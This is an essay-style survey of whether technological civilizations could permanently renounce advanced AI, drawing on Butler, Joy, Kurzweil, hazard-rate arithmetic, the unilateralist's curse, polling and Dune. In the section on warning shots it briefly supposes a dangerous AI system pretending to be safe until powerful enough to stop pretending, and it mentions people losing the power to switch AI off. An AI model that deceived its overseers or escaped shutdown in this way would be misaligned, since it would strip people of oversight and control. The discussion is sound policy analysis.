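# Whether technological civilizations could permanently give up artificial intelligence

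## What it would mean to give up AI for good

Relinquishment is a society's decision to do without a technology it has or could develop, with no planned end date. For artificial intelligence, this would mean that a civilization able to build advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work) decides never to build it, or to stop building it, and keeps to that decision for thousands of years or longer. No society has attempted this. Whether one could succeed is an open question, and the evidence comes from game theory, the history of earlier renunciations and, less directly, astronomy.

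If every civilization that can build advanced AI eventually does so, renouncing it can at most delay it, and people who fear the technology can influence only when it arrives and who controls it. If a renunciation can last, they can also try to prevent advanced AI permanently. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. In one of them, which they call a cultural plateau, humanity bans research towards extremely powerful AI. Whether a renunciation can last also affects what we should expect elsewhere in the universe. The astronomer and historian of science Steven Dick has proposed that most intelligence in the cosmos is artificial, which would be unlikely if civilizations commonly gave AI up.

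### From Butler to Kurzweil

The idea is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, describing machines as a kind of life that evolves and might one day supplant people. He used this idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an isolated country whose people have destroyed their machines. Centuries before the story begins, a professor there wrote a book to prove that machines would overtake the human race. The professor feared the speed at which machines were changing, not any machine that then existed, and wanted to check them while people still could.

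The professor's book won the country over, but it led to a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists that is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won, using every modern weapon and several new ones. They burned the treatises on mechanics and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff, which narrowly excluded a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, after years of arguing over whether to keep the mangle.

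Relinquishment became a serious proposal in April 2000, when Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us*. The essay covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which included machines as intelligent as people. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large, guarded facilities, but Joy argued that the newer technologies could copy themselves and that using them would take only knowledge, so a small group could do what once took a state. Joy considered and rejected leaving Earth and building defensive shields as ways to escape the danger. The essay instead proposed relinquishment, which meant "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" and to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

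Joy's models were the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. Joy expected verification to be difficult but not impossible, and to be harder when forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work. The weapons treaties are therefore only a partly encouraging precedent, because intelligent machines have far more peaceful uses than nerve gas does. Joy recognized this problem, and also that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely: "Once they are out, they are out." The essay also quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined technology arising on many worlds, where some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish.

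Max More, a futurist who favoured enhancing human beings through technology, answered Joy within weeks. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied in October. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he accepted that the dangers were real and wrote that relinquishment "at the right level" belonged in any responsible response to them. He disagreed with Joy about the level, or "granularity". He thought renouncing all technology, as the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski had demanded, was neither desirable nor feasible. He called giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology "untenable", because nanotechnology was the far end of a general trend towards smaller devices, which countless projects with different goals were advancing. Kurzweil endorsed "fine-grained" relinquishment,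 which gives up particular dangerous designs but keeps the field. His example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop physical entities able to replicate themselves in a natural environment.

Kurzweil had two further objections to broad bans. He argued that any company or nation that gave up technological progress in a competitive world would be committing economic suicide, and that work on a forbidden field would continue underground, in the hands of the least responsible people. The second objection is strong if a few people can continue the work with ordinary equipment, but weak if they would need a large, conspicuous industrial plant. The fine-grained alternative is harder to apply to AI than to nanotechnology. A nanotechnologist can leave out self-replication and still make useful materials, but the general ability that makes an advanced AI system dangerous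 is also most of what makes it useful, so there may be no separate dangerous design to leave out.

### What counts as relinquishment

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas took up Joy's question for AI and distinguished delaying a technology from restraint, a decision to withhold it indefinitely. Maas counts a society as restrained even if it develops the technology, as long as it doesn't deploy it. That definition is too broad for advanced AI, because a theft or a change of government could put a finished system into use. Relinquishment here means not having such a system at all.

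A pause, by contrast, is a halt meant to end when a date passes or a condition is met. A proposal to stop work until somebody can show that advanced AI would stay under human control is therefore a pause, even if it lasts a century. Relinquishment and a pause can look the same from outside for a long time, but during a pause researchers keep working towards the condition that would end it, while under relinquishment no research result is supposed to reopen the matter. "For good" describes the outcome, which no legislature can guarantee, because later generations could repeal even a ban written to last forever.

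A civilization can also lack advanced AI without having given it up. If it loses its chip factories in a war, it stops building AI but may start again as soon as it recovers. The science may also be too hard, which Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau. Or nobody may think of the invention. Maas cites the flying shuttle, which reached weavers only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner.

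Some cases fall in between. Humanity might ban advanced AI without knowing that it was impossible anyway, in which case the ban would hold perfectly but would not be evidence of anyone's self-control. Research might also gradually stop because funders lost interest and the field lost its standing. Cappelen and colleagues let the reader decide whether to call that scientific failure or a cultural choice. Under the definition used here, it becomes relinquishment only once somebody decides that the work should not resume. This matters for reading the historical record, where it is usually easier to establish that a technology disappeared than that anybody decided to give it up.

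Keeping AI as a limited tool can mean two things. A civilization might build advanced AI and confine it to narrow duties under close supervision. In that case it has given up nothing and depends on the supervision working. Or it might keep narrow software, such as a chess program or a route planner, and refuse to build anything with general ability, which is the mildest form of giving up advanced AI.

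### Three grades of ban

How much a civilization gives up depends on where it puts the line, and Cappelen and colleagues sketch three places to put it.

The mildest ban would allow current systems and forbid stronger ones. People would keep the tools they already use but forgo whatever stronger systems would have discovered or produced. That loss may be very large, but it is easy to accept because nobody can see it. Such a ban is difficult to define because, as the philosophers put it, "the line will be fuzzy". AI ability has no natural unit. Regulators could cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but developers with better methods get more ability from the same number of operations. Regulators could test for abilities directly, but only after someone had built the forbidden system. An old model can also gain new abilities when somebody connects it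 to better software or lets it work on a problem for longer. Regulators would also need to set a cutoff date for "current" systems, and each year of negotiation would push that date back.

A second, stricter ban would cover all machine learning, meaning software that acquires its behaviour by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The rationale is that optimization algorithms, the procedures that do the adjusting, are the root of the danger, and every machine-learning system contains them. A society that accepted this ban would lose its chatbots and most machine translation, speech recognition, spam filtering and automated reading of medical scans. This ban would be easier to define than the first, but its limits would still be unclear. Fitting a straight line to a scatter of measurements is also optimization, and astronomers were doing it by hand two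 hundred years ago, so a broad wording would outlaw ordinary statistics. A narrow wording would leave other methods legal. Many AI researchers spent decades on symbolic systems, in which people write the rules themselves, and Maas notes that early commitments of money and hardware to that approach may have held neural networks back by decades. Symbolic systems never came close to advanced AI, but a ban on one method would encourage people to look for another, and over thousands of years many people would have time to do so.

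The most radical ban would end all artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. This would give up a large part of what industrial societies have built since the middle of the twentieth century, including the computers that settle payments, forecast the weather, and would help inspectors act against violators. But it comes closest to a clear line, since nobody can train a model without a machine to train it on. Some cases would still be hard to classify. Thermostats and punched-card looms compute in a limited sense, and a roomful of clerks can carry out any program with pencil and paper, though very slowly. Drawing this line in practice might resemble the Erewhonians' quarrel over the mangle.

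On Kurzweil's scale, the freeze is closest to fine-grained relinquishment, the ban on machine learning is the abandonment of a field, which he thought untenable, and the ban on computation goes much of the way toward Kaczynski's position. A stricter ban is harder to break. Under a freeze, the chips, engineers and methods all remain, so a violator only has to take the next step. In a world without computers, a violator would first have to rebuild an industry, which takes years and is hard to hide. But a stricter ban also hurts more people every day, which gives more of them a reason to want it gone. It is not obvious which effect would matter more over a long period, and the philosophers do not say which grade of ban they think would last best.

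Giving up AI is harder for a civilization that already uses it. A civilization could in principle foresee advanced AI and turn away before building any of its forerunners, but humanity in 2026 no longer has that choice. More than a billion people use AI, and OpenAI, in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), put its own weekly users at 1.2 billion. Stopping would take away something people have arranged their work and businesses around, while a civilization that never started would only go without something unfamiliar. Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return" as AI settles into private life, culture and the economy. Butler's professor had the same worry about steam power. He thought its sudden withdrawal would bring anarchy, and concluded that delay would only make the break worse. Trained models are also files, so anyone enforcing a ban on them would have to find every copy. A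 freeze avoids most of these problems, which is probably its main political attraction. A civilization that stops after using AI does have one advantage over one that never began, because its people have seen what AI does and can argue for a ban from experience rather than theory alone.

### How long is long enough

A ban may last for years only because nobody has tested it. Cappelen and colleagues set a higher standard when they write that a protective ban has to be an equilibrium, a state that the parties have no good reason to leave. Because somebody will break the ban sooner or later, stability in this sense requires that the others restore it before advanced AI exists.

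What it takes to give up AI depends heavily on how long the ban must last. Over 100 years, the founders will die and their grandchildren will decide whether to continue it, but many of the same states will still exist, and lawyers will still be able to read the treaty. A century is ambitious but not absurd, since the biological weapons convention that Joy admired has already lasted a little over half that long.

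Ten thousand years is about twice as long as people have had writing. No state or legal code has lasted nearly that long. Cappelen and colleagues looked at how accidents turned the public against airships and nuclear power, but they acknowledge that none of their examples has shaped technology for even a thousand years. Joy mentions a foundation that is building a clock to run for 10,000 years. Maintaining a ban for that long would be harder than keeping a clock running, because people in every generation would have to refuse something they might want.

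A million years is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. By then the descendants of those who made the ban might be a different species, or several, living too far apart to reach one another easily. This is the span that matters for the question about the universe, because some stars are billions of years older than the Sun. On that timescale, a civilization that abstained for 10,000 years and then built AI would be almost indistinguishable from one that had never abstained.

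### The four conditions

Whatever the span, a lasting ban has to meet four conditions.

- **A lasting motive.** People must still have a reason to keep the ban when nobody alive remembers why their ancestors adopted it.
- **Rivals who abstain.** Every other faction, meaning any state, company, group or settlement able to build advanced AI on its own, must hold back too.
- **Breaches caught and reversed.** When a faction defects, which is to say breaks the ban openly or in secret, others must find out and undo the breach in time.
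- **A ban handed on.** Institutions must teach each generation what the rule forbids and supply people able to enforce it.

Butler's imaginary country has a version of each. When the narrator, a foreign traveller, arrives four or five centuries after the revolution, the fear that drove it has faded. People now reject the machines out of habit and think only a lunatic would consider bringing them back. Mountains keep rivals out. The law still ranks invention among the worst crimes, but offences are so rare that the authorities are lenient about the watch in the traveller's pocket. Scholars have dug up the surviving fragments of the old machines and written treatises on what each one did. Their work preserves the memory of the ban, along with much of the knowledge needed to break it.

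In Butler's sequel, *Erewhon Revisited Twenty Years Later*, the inhabitants have founded a religion on the traveller's escape by balloon and repealed the laws against machinery. A novel is no evidence about the odds, but this one shows how the conditions depend on one another: habit could substitute for a motive, and a lax law was good enough, as long as no outsiders arrived. A civilization with a single government would have no rivals to worry about and could manage with less inspection, though it would then depend entirely on that government never changing its mind. Rivals and secret projects are probably the greater danger over a century, but over ten thousand years a ban that had dealt with both could still fail because the people maintaining it had forgotten its purpose or come to want something else.

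## The arithmetic of restraint across many factions and centuries

The main argument that a ban on advanced AI must eventually fail is statistical. Even if a breach is unlikely in any one year, a permanent ban requires every faction to comply every year.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, reasoned in the same way about space travel. Some had suggested that advanced civilizations stay at home because they prefer spiritual contemplation. Hart replied that this might explain why the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega did not come here in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might care less about contemplation and more about travel. Even if the Vegans never changed, the explanation would have to hold for every other civilization throughout its history. An explanation that held 90% of the time would not be enough. The case against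 a lasting AI ban is the same argument with factions in place of civilizations, and a simple probability model shows how strong it is.

### Ten factions and a constant hazard

Suppose that N factions could build advanced AI, and that each has the same small chance h of doing so in any given year. Suppose also that they act independently, that h never changes, and that a single breach ends the ban for good. One faction abstains for a year with probability 1 − h. The chance that all of them abstain for T years is 1 − h multiplied by itself N × T times, which for small h is almost exactly

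exp(−NhT),

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Only the product of the three numbers counts, so ten factions over a century carry the same risk as one faction over a millennium.

If each of ten factions has a hazard of 0.1% a year, the total hazard is 1% a year. Their ban then has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a millennium. Its half-life, the time it has an even chance of outlasting, is 0.693/(Nh), or about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, each faction's hazard would have to be about 1 in 144,000 a year, and for a million years, about 1 in 14 million a year.

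The model shows what must be true of h for a ban to last, but it does not measure h, and the 0.1% is only a round number. A short record of success could not show that h is low enough either. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) discusses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened. If we start out knowing nothing about the yearly chance of failure, the rule puts the chance of failure in the next year at 1 in n + 2 after n years without one. Fifty years without a failure would bring the estimate for the whole ban down to 1 in 52. An even chance of lasting 10,000 years requires a yearly chance of about 1 in 14,400, and it would take more than 14,000 years without a failure to establish that from the record alone. An argument that the hazard is that low therefore has to rest on the motives and institutions that would keep it low.

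Factions are also unlikely to be equally cautious. Their hazards add together, so the least cautious faction can account for nearly all of the total. If one faction has a hazard of 1% a year and nine others have 0.01% each, the half-life is about 64 years, and removing the nine careful factions would raise it only to 69. The number of factions can also change. If the computing power needed for advanced AI fell so far that a thousand groups could build it, each with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the half-life would be about eight months.

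### Reversed breaches and shared crises

A ban can survive a breach if others find it and undo it before the project succeeds. If each faction breaks the ban at a rate h, and others stop a share q of breaches in time, the hazard from each faction is h(1 − q). With ten factions that each break the ban at a rate of 0.1% a year, a q of 0.99 raises the ban's half-life from 69 years to about 6,900. Making every faction a hundred times less likely to break the ban would have the same effect.

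But 99% is a demanding rate. Ten such factions would commit about a hundred breaches in 10,000 years, and enforcers with q = 0.99 would have a 37% chance of stopping them all. An even chance requires a rate of 99.3% over 10,000 years and about 99.993% over a million. The formula also applies only if the enforcers' chance of stopping one breach is independent of whether they stopped the others. In practice, a method that hid one project could hide the next, and a high success rate against clumsy violators would be weak evidence that enforcers could stop skilled ones.

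Factions are not fully independent either. Suppose half of each faction's 0.1% annual risk of breaking the ban comes from its own politics and half from shared crises, such as a world war, in which all ten would break it together. The risks from internal politics add up to 0.5% a year across the ten factions, but the shared risk counts only once, at 0.05%. The total hazard is 0.55% a year, which raises the half-life without enforcement from 69 years to 126. If the factions always broke the ban together, the half-life would be about 690 years, the same as for a single faction.

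Once there is enforcement, shared crises do more harm than good. Nine loyal factions may be able to stop a tenth, but if all ten defect at once, nobody is left to stop them. If enforcers reverse 99% of the private breaches and none of the shared ones, the half-life is about 1,260 years, compared with 6,900 if every breach were private.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) describes the same weakness in a scheme for preserving computer data. Someone stores a file on one hard drive, adds another drive every year and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of surviving a year, the file has a 29% chance of lasting for ever, because the chance that all the drives fail in the same year keeps shrinking. But this requires the drives to fail independently. Any constant yearly chance of a disaster that destroys them all, however small, reduces the chance of lasting for ever to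 zero. Similarly, adding more factions willing to enforce a ban does not help against a crisis that changes all their minds.

### Hazards that change over time

People argued over the same arithmetic during the Cold War. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) describes a milder version of this claim, in which a 1% chance of war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. (At constant odds it would be about 87%.) Nye objects that this treats history as a series of coin flips, although people learn from what happens. War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders in 1962. A breach of an AI ban that others caught in time might similarly lower the hazard afterwards, while one that went unpunished might raise it.

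If the hazard falls fast enough that its sum over all the years stays finite, the ban has a positive chance of lasting forever. Otherwise, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero. Statisticians call the chance of lasting forever the cure fraction when they consider subjects who might never die, as in *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age.

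Even if the risk of war halved every year, it would never reach zero, which Nye reports as another argument for inevitability. But yearly risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to only 2%. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total risk for all time is about 5%. Eubanks expresses such sums as "years at risk", the number of years at the starting risk that would be as dangerous as the entire future. In Garwin's example, it is five.

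If the total hazard to an AI ban starts at 1% a year and decays exponentially with a time constant of 50 years, it falls to about 37% of its earlier level every 50 years. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, so the chance that the ban lasts forever is exp(−0.5), about 61%. If the hazard is instead 1% divided by 1 + t/50, where t is the ban's age in years, it starts at the same level and at first falls at the same rate, but later falls only in proportion to 1/t. Each doubling of the ban's age then adds about the same amount to the cumulative hazard, without limit, so the chance of survival tends to zero. The table compares these two cases with a constant hazard and with one that is constant but unknown.

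| Yearly hazard for the whole ban | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Constant but unknown, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2% | 43% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1% at first, later falling as 1/t | 58% | 22% | 7% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1% at first, falling exponentially | 65% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

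The 61% is less encouraging than it looks. The exponential curve requires the hazard to be below 1 in 2 million a year by the ban's 500th year, and about 1 in 50 billion by its 1,000th. If the hazard stopped falling and stayed at some low level, the ban would eventually fail, although that could take longer than anyone cares about. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows that if people cut the yearly risk by the same percentage every year, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. The probability goes to 1 if they make no cuts, or if the percentage cuts shrink at a constant rate. With cuts of a fifth, a tenth, a twentieth and so on, for example, a 1% hazard never falls below about 0.65%.

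The second row of the table comes from Ord's work on the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. If nobody knows a ban's hazard, its survival is evidence that the hazard is low, because fragile bans tend to fail early. Under Ord's assumptions, a ban that has lasted a long time has about an even chance of lasting as long again. Its prospects look better because observers have learned more about it, not because it has become stronger. The effect eventually fades if the hazard is certain to exceed some minimum above zero. A ban has essentially no chance of reaching 10,000 years if its hazard is known to be 1%, but a 1 in 200 chance if the hazard is unknown and averages 1%.

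The hazard could also rise. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, consider a ban that covers only the use of advanced AI and lets research continue. They expect the temptation to deploy the systems to grow as the systems improve, until the ban becomes hard to sustain. A ban on research would avoid that problem, but cheaper computing could have a similar effect. A constant total hazard of 0.01% a year gives a half-life of about 6,900 years. If the hazard starts at that level but doubles every 50 years, the half-life is about 330 years, and starting with a hazard ten times lower adds only about 165 years. Ord found that exponential growth in the hazard also removes the Lindy effect, which may be why very old people do not have longer and longer lives ahead of them.

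### The unilateralist's curse

The chance h should include breaches caused by misjudgment as well as those caused by greed or fear. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a source of breaches that would remain even if every faction cared only about the common good. When several parties can each take an action alone, and each judges independently whether it would be good, the most optimistic one determines whether it happens. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody's estimate is badly wrong.

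Imagine five governments, each asking whether building advanced AI would be good for the world. Suppose the true value is −1, so that building it would be harmful, and that each government's estimate differs from the truth by a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Any one government has a 16% chance, p, of wrongly concluding that it should build. The chance P that at least one of them does so is

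P = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

which comes to 58% for five governments. For four it is almost exactly half, and for twenty it is 97%. If the five had voted and kept to the result, a majority would have been wrong only about 3% of the time. The same calculation applies to successive generations that reconsider the question. If five governments reached fresh, independent judgments in each of 20 generations, the harm would have to be about two and a half times the typical error for the ban to have an even chance of surviving them all.

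Bostrom and colleagues cite the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical example. In 1939 Rotblat realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was a greater danger than disclosure and told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case also shows that a person who sincerely decides to abstain can reverse that decision within months if circumstances change.

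The philosophers suggest that parties can escape the curse by sharing what they know, voting, or demanding a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one of their examples, where all parties know the odds, the best threshold for action rises from 0.54 for two parties to 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the curse does not afflict every agent, since those who know they are fallible act more conservatively. But to allow for its own fallibility, a faction must recognize its situation and estimate how many others share it, and those running a secret project may know neither.

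In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere, but would be unlikely to do so over the world's objections. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small chances of enormous harm, and considers future AI an example of all three.

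Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection that much of what we now call progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. This matters for AI because the arithmetic works against mistaken bans as well as wise ones. If building AI had a true value of +1, the chance that all five governments would wrongly abstain would be about 1 in 10,000. But because wise bans can fail too, a ban's failure is poor evidence that it was wrong. The opposite problem arises when a treaty needs every state to ratify it, because the most sceptical state can then prevent the ban from starting.

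### Why the argument is lopsided

In all these calculations a ban can end but is never restored, because having built advanced AI may be an absorbing state, meaning a condition that is never left once entered. Copies and dependence already make AI hard to withdraw, and people might also lose the power to switch it off. By default, each generation has to choose abstention again, so a civilization can abstain for 9,999 years, build AI in the next, and never abstain again.

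Much depends on the assumption that a civilization never gives up advanced AI once it has built it. Suppose instead that a civilization that abstains has a 1% chance each year of building it, and one that has built it has a 0.1% chance each year of giving it up. Over a very long time, the civilization would move back and forth and spend about 9% of its years without AI. If the chance of giving it up were zero, that share would fall to zero.

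But a ban can also become permanent. Suppose that in each year of a ban there is a 1% chance that it fails and a 0.5% chance that something makes it permanent, such as a world government that can't be overthrown and never changes the rule. One civilization in three then ends up with a permanent ban. This is an extreme case of a hazard that falls over time, since the yearly chance of failure drops to zero once the ban is permanent. A civilization could also go extinct while its ban is still in force, in which case the ban never fails. Restraint is therefore certain to fail eventually only if the yearly chances of failure add up without limit and nothing else can end the process first.

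It is harder to say whether anything could make a ban permanent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could enforce a policy, such as a ban on certain weapons, for at least millions of years. But the argument assumes that the institution has artificial general intelligence (AI able to perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) to preserve its goals and do its work. A civilization that enforced a ban on advanced AI this way would already have built the technology it was banning. The paper does describe it as plausible that AI well below human level in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, would be enough.

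## Why a civilization would renounce AI, and whether the motive would last

A ban's chance of failing in any given year depends largely on how much people still want it. A civilization might renounce AI because people fear it, because they want to keep human life and work much as they are, because their religion forbids it, or because its rulers or workers expect to be worse off with it. If the motive later fades, the yearly chance of failure rises, and the ban is less likely to last even if nothing else changes.

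### Caution

Most current proposals to restrict AI are motivated by caution. Caution can produce a ban only if enough powerful people feel it at the same time, and Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

One route is reflection, in which the major governments conclude after a long public debate that extremely powerful AI is too dangerous to build. The philosophers cite the end of chattel slavery as a precedent, and it does at least show that societies can abandon something profitable on moral grounds. Another route is persuasion by AI, in which people lack the wisdom to stop but their AI systems talk them into it. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AI systems would not want to improve themselves, since a more capable successor might not share their goals. This route requires extraordinarily persuasive AI. Such AI is close to what the ban would forbid, and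 it could presumably also persuade people to lift the ban later.

The remaining route is accidents, or "warning shots". An accident could convince people that the danger is real and give rival governments something specific to agree on, such as a ban on the ability that caused the harm. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to have this effect if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if engineers could not have prevented it with a small adjustment. Large accidents are more persuasive but less likely, and a large enough one would leave no survivors to agree on a ban. A near miss might be enough, and so might an accident faked by supporters of a ban. But the number of deaths is a poor guide to how people will react. Air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and car crashes more than a million, yet neither cars nor polluting machines are banned. The Three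 Mile Island accident of 1979 injured nobody and still set back nuclear reactor construction.

Cappelen and colleagues also conclude that if small accidents would bring about a ban, safety work that prevents them could make a ban less likely, so it might be better to let some accidents happen and exploit them. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible, because it would expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt that it would work. Companies that profit from AI could describe a minor accident as a glitch they have since fixed, and a nearly fatal one could come too late for anyone to regain control. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system could pretend to be safe until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

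Fear of AI is now common. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that the world did not yet face a "clear and present danger" from AI, a remark Cappelen and colleagues quote to show how far off agreement was. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the result of a poll published in October.

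Voters give firmer answers when pollsters ask about superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building it. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that about two-thirds supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also ban superintelligence. Neither result shows whether voters want a permanent ban.

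### A prohibition with an exit

The best-known call for such a ban sets conditions for lifting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public firmly supports the work. The signatories did not oppose AI in general, and the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, describes AI tools as a possible source of human flourishing.

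An early commentary, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, counted 32,214 signatories. The Future of Life Institute later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and counted five Nobel laureates.

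The prohibition is a pause, because it ends when its conditions are met. It could last forever if scientists never agreed or the public never consented, but the signatories have not asked for a permanent ban. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the firmest advocates of an international ban, accept that it could one day end.

These conditions also show how people can become less cautious for good reasons. Someone who objects to AI only because it is dangerous should stop objecting once someone shows how to make it safe. But a consensus that it is safe can be wrong. After two centuries without superintelligence, scientists would have to judge its safety from theory and from weaker systems. Over 10,000 years, many people would propose solutions, and the prohibition would fail if scientists and the public accepted a single bad one.

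People can also forget the danger even if nobody claims to have solved it. A ban that works prevents the accidents that would remind people why they need it. Parents who have never seen a case of polio find it easier to doubt the vaccine, and a society that had gone 500 years without advanced AI would know its dangers only from books. A survivable accident every few generations might preserve a ban better than perfect compliance would.

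### Preserving human life and work

Some people would refuse AI even if it were perfectly safe, because they value a world in which humans do the work, make the discoveries and raise their children without superior minds to consult. The environmental writer Bill McKibben set out this view in full in *Enough* (2003), which is mostly about altering the genes of embryos but also covers nanotechnology and intelligent machines. He argues that people in rich societies already have enough technology to live well, and that much of what gives life meaning depends on effort and limits.

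One of McKibben's examples is running a marathon. A runner whose parents had bought genes for endurance could not know how much of the achievement was the runner's own, and the race would lose most of its point. The same reasoning applies to a mathematician or a nurse working alongside machines that do every part of the job better. McKibben still accepts gene therapy for sick patients, but he rejects changes that their descendants would inherit.

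Proof that AI is safe would not remove this motive, because it depends on taste rather than on a danger, and tastes can change. People tend to regard the machines they grew up with as part of ordinary life, and few now think that the tractor took the meaning out of farming. Children who grow up with AI tutors and companions may find nothing in the older way of life that they want to protect. Value drift, the gradual change in what a society wants, could end support for the ban without anybody arguing against it.

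The same attachment to the familiar could also help sustain a ban once it was old. After a century without advanced AI, people would have grown up without it and would want to keep the world they knew. Butler's Erewhonians had reached this stage, and the Amish have selectively refused modern technology for generations. So this kind of motive may be weakest at the start, when people have to give up something they already use.

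Its other weakness is that human life is part of what it is meant to preserve. A parent whose child has an incurable disease may care very little about the dignity of unaided research. Americans polled by CBS News were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and worried that it might take jobs, and one person can hold both attitudes. Every generation under a ban would include millions of people dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and their families would have a strong reason to question the ban.

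### Religious prohibition

A religious rule can last without a visible danger or a shared taste. Believers can teach it to children as a command, so each generation does not have to work out the reasons again. The best-known fictional model is the Butlerian Jihad in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965). Many readers think the name alludes to Samuel Butler. About 10,000 years before the story begins, humans destroyed computers, thinking machines and conscious robots in an uprising that lasted almost a century. The survivors wrote a commandment into their scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

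Herbert gave this society substitutes for what it had lost. People called Mentats train from childhood to calculate and analyse as computers once did, and the navigators of a Spacing Guild guide starships using a drug that lets them glimpse the future. These substitutes help sustain the ban as much as the commandment does, because they make it bearable and create powerful groups who would lose their position if the machines came back. Real civilizations may not have such substitutes, since nobody can train a person to do what a large AI system does.

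Even in the novels, the rule weakens. In the opening chapter, a senior member of a religious order tells the young hero that the commandment should have forbidden machines that counterfeit a human mind, which is a slightly different rule. The planet Ix makes its living from devices close to the limit of what the ban allows. In the later books, its engineers build a machine that can replace the Guild's navigators, and the god-emperor who presides over the ban uses an Ixian device to record his thoughts.

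Real religious rules have changed in similar ways. Medieval church councils condemned lending money at interest. Theologians then found more and more circumstances in which a lender could properly ask for compensation, and by the nineteenth century Rome, without having repealed the teaching, was telling confessors not to trouble Catholics who charged a moderate rate. A commandment against machines in the likeness of a mind would be even easier to reinterpret, because people could argue about what counts as a mind. A religion can also split, and a single breakaway sect with a more permissive reading could break the ban.

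The Catholic Church has unusual experience among existing religious bodies in passing down its teaching, and Pope Leo XIV has made AI a priority. His encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good instead of profit, according to the Associated Press summary in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026).

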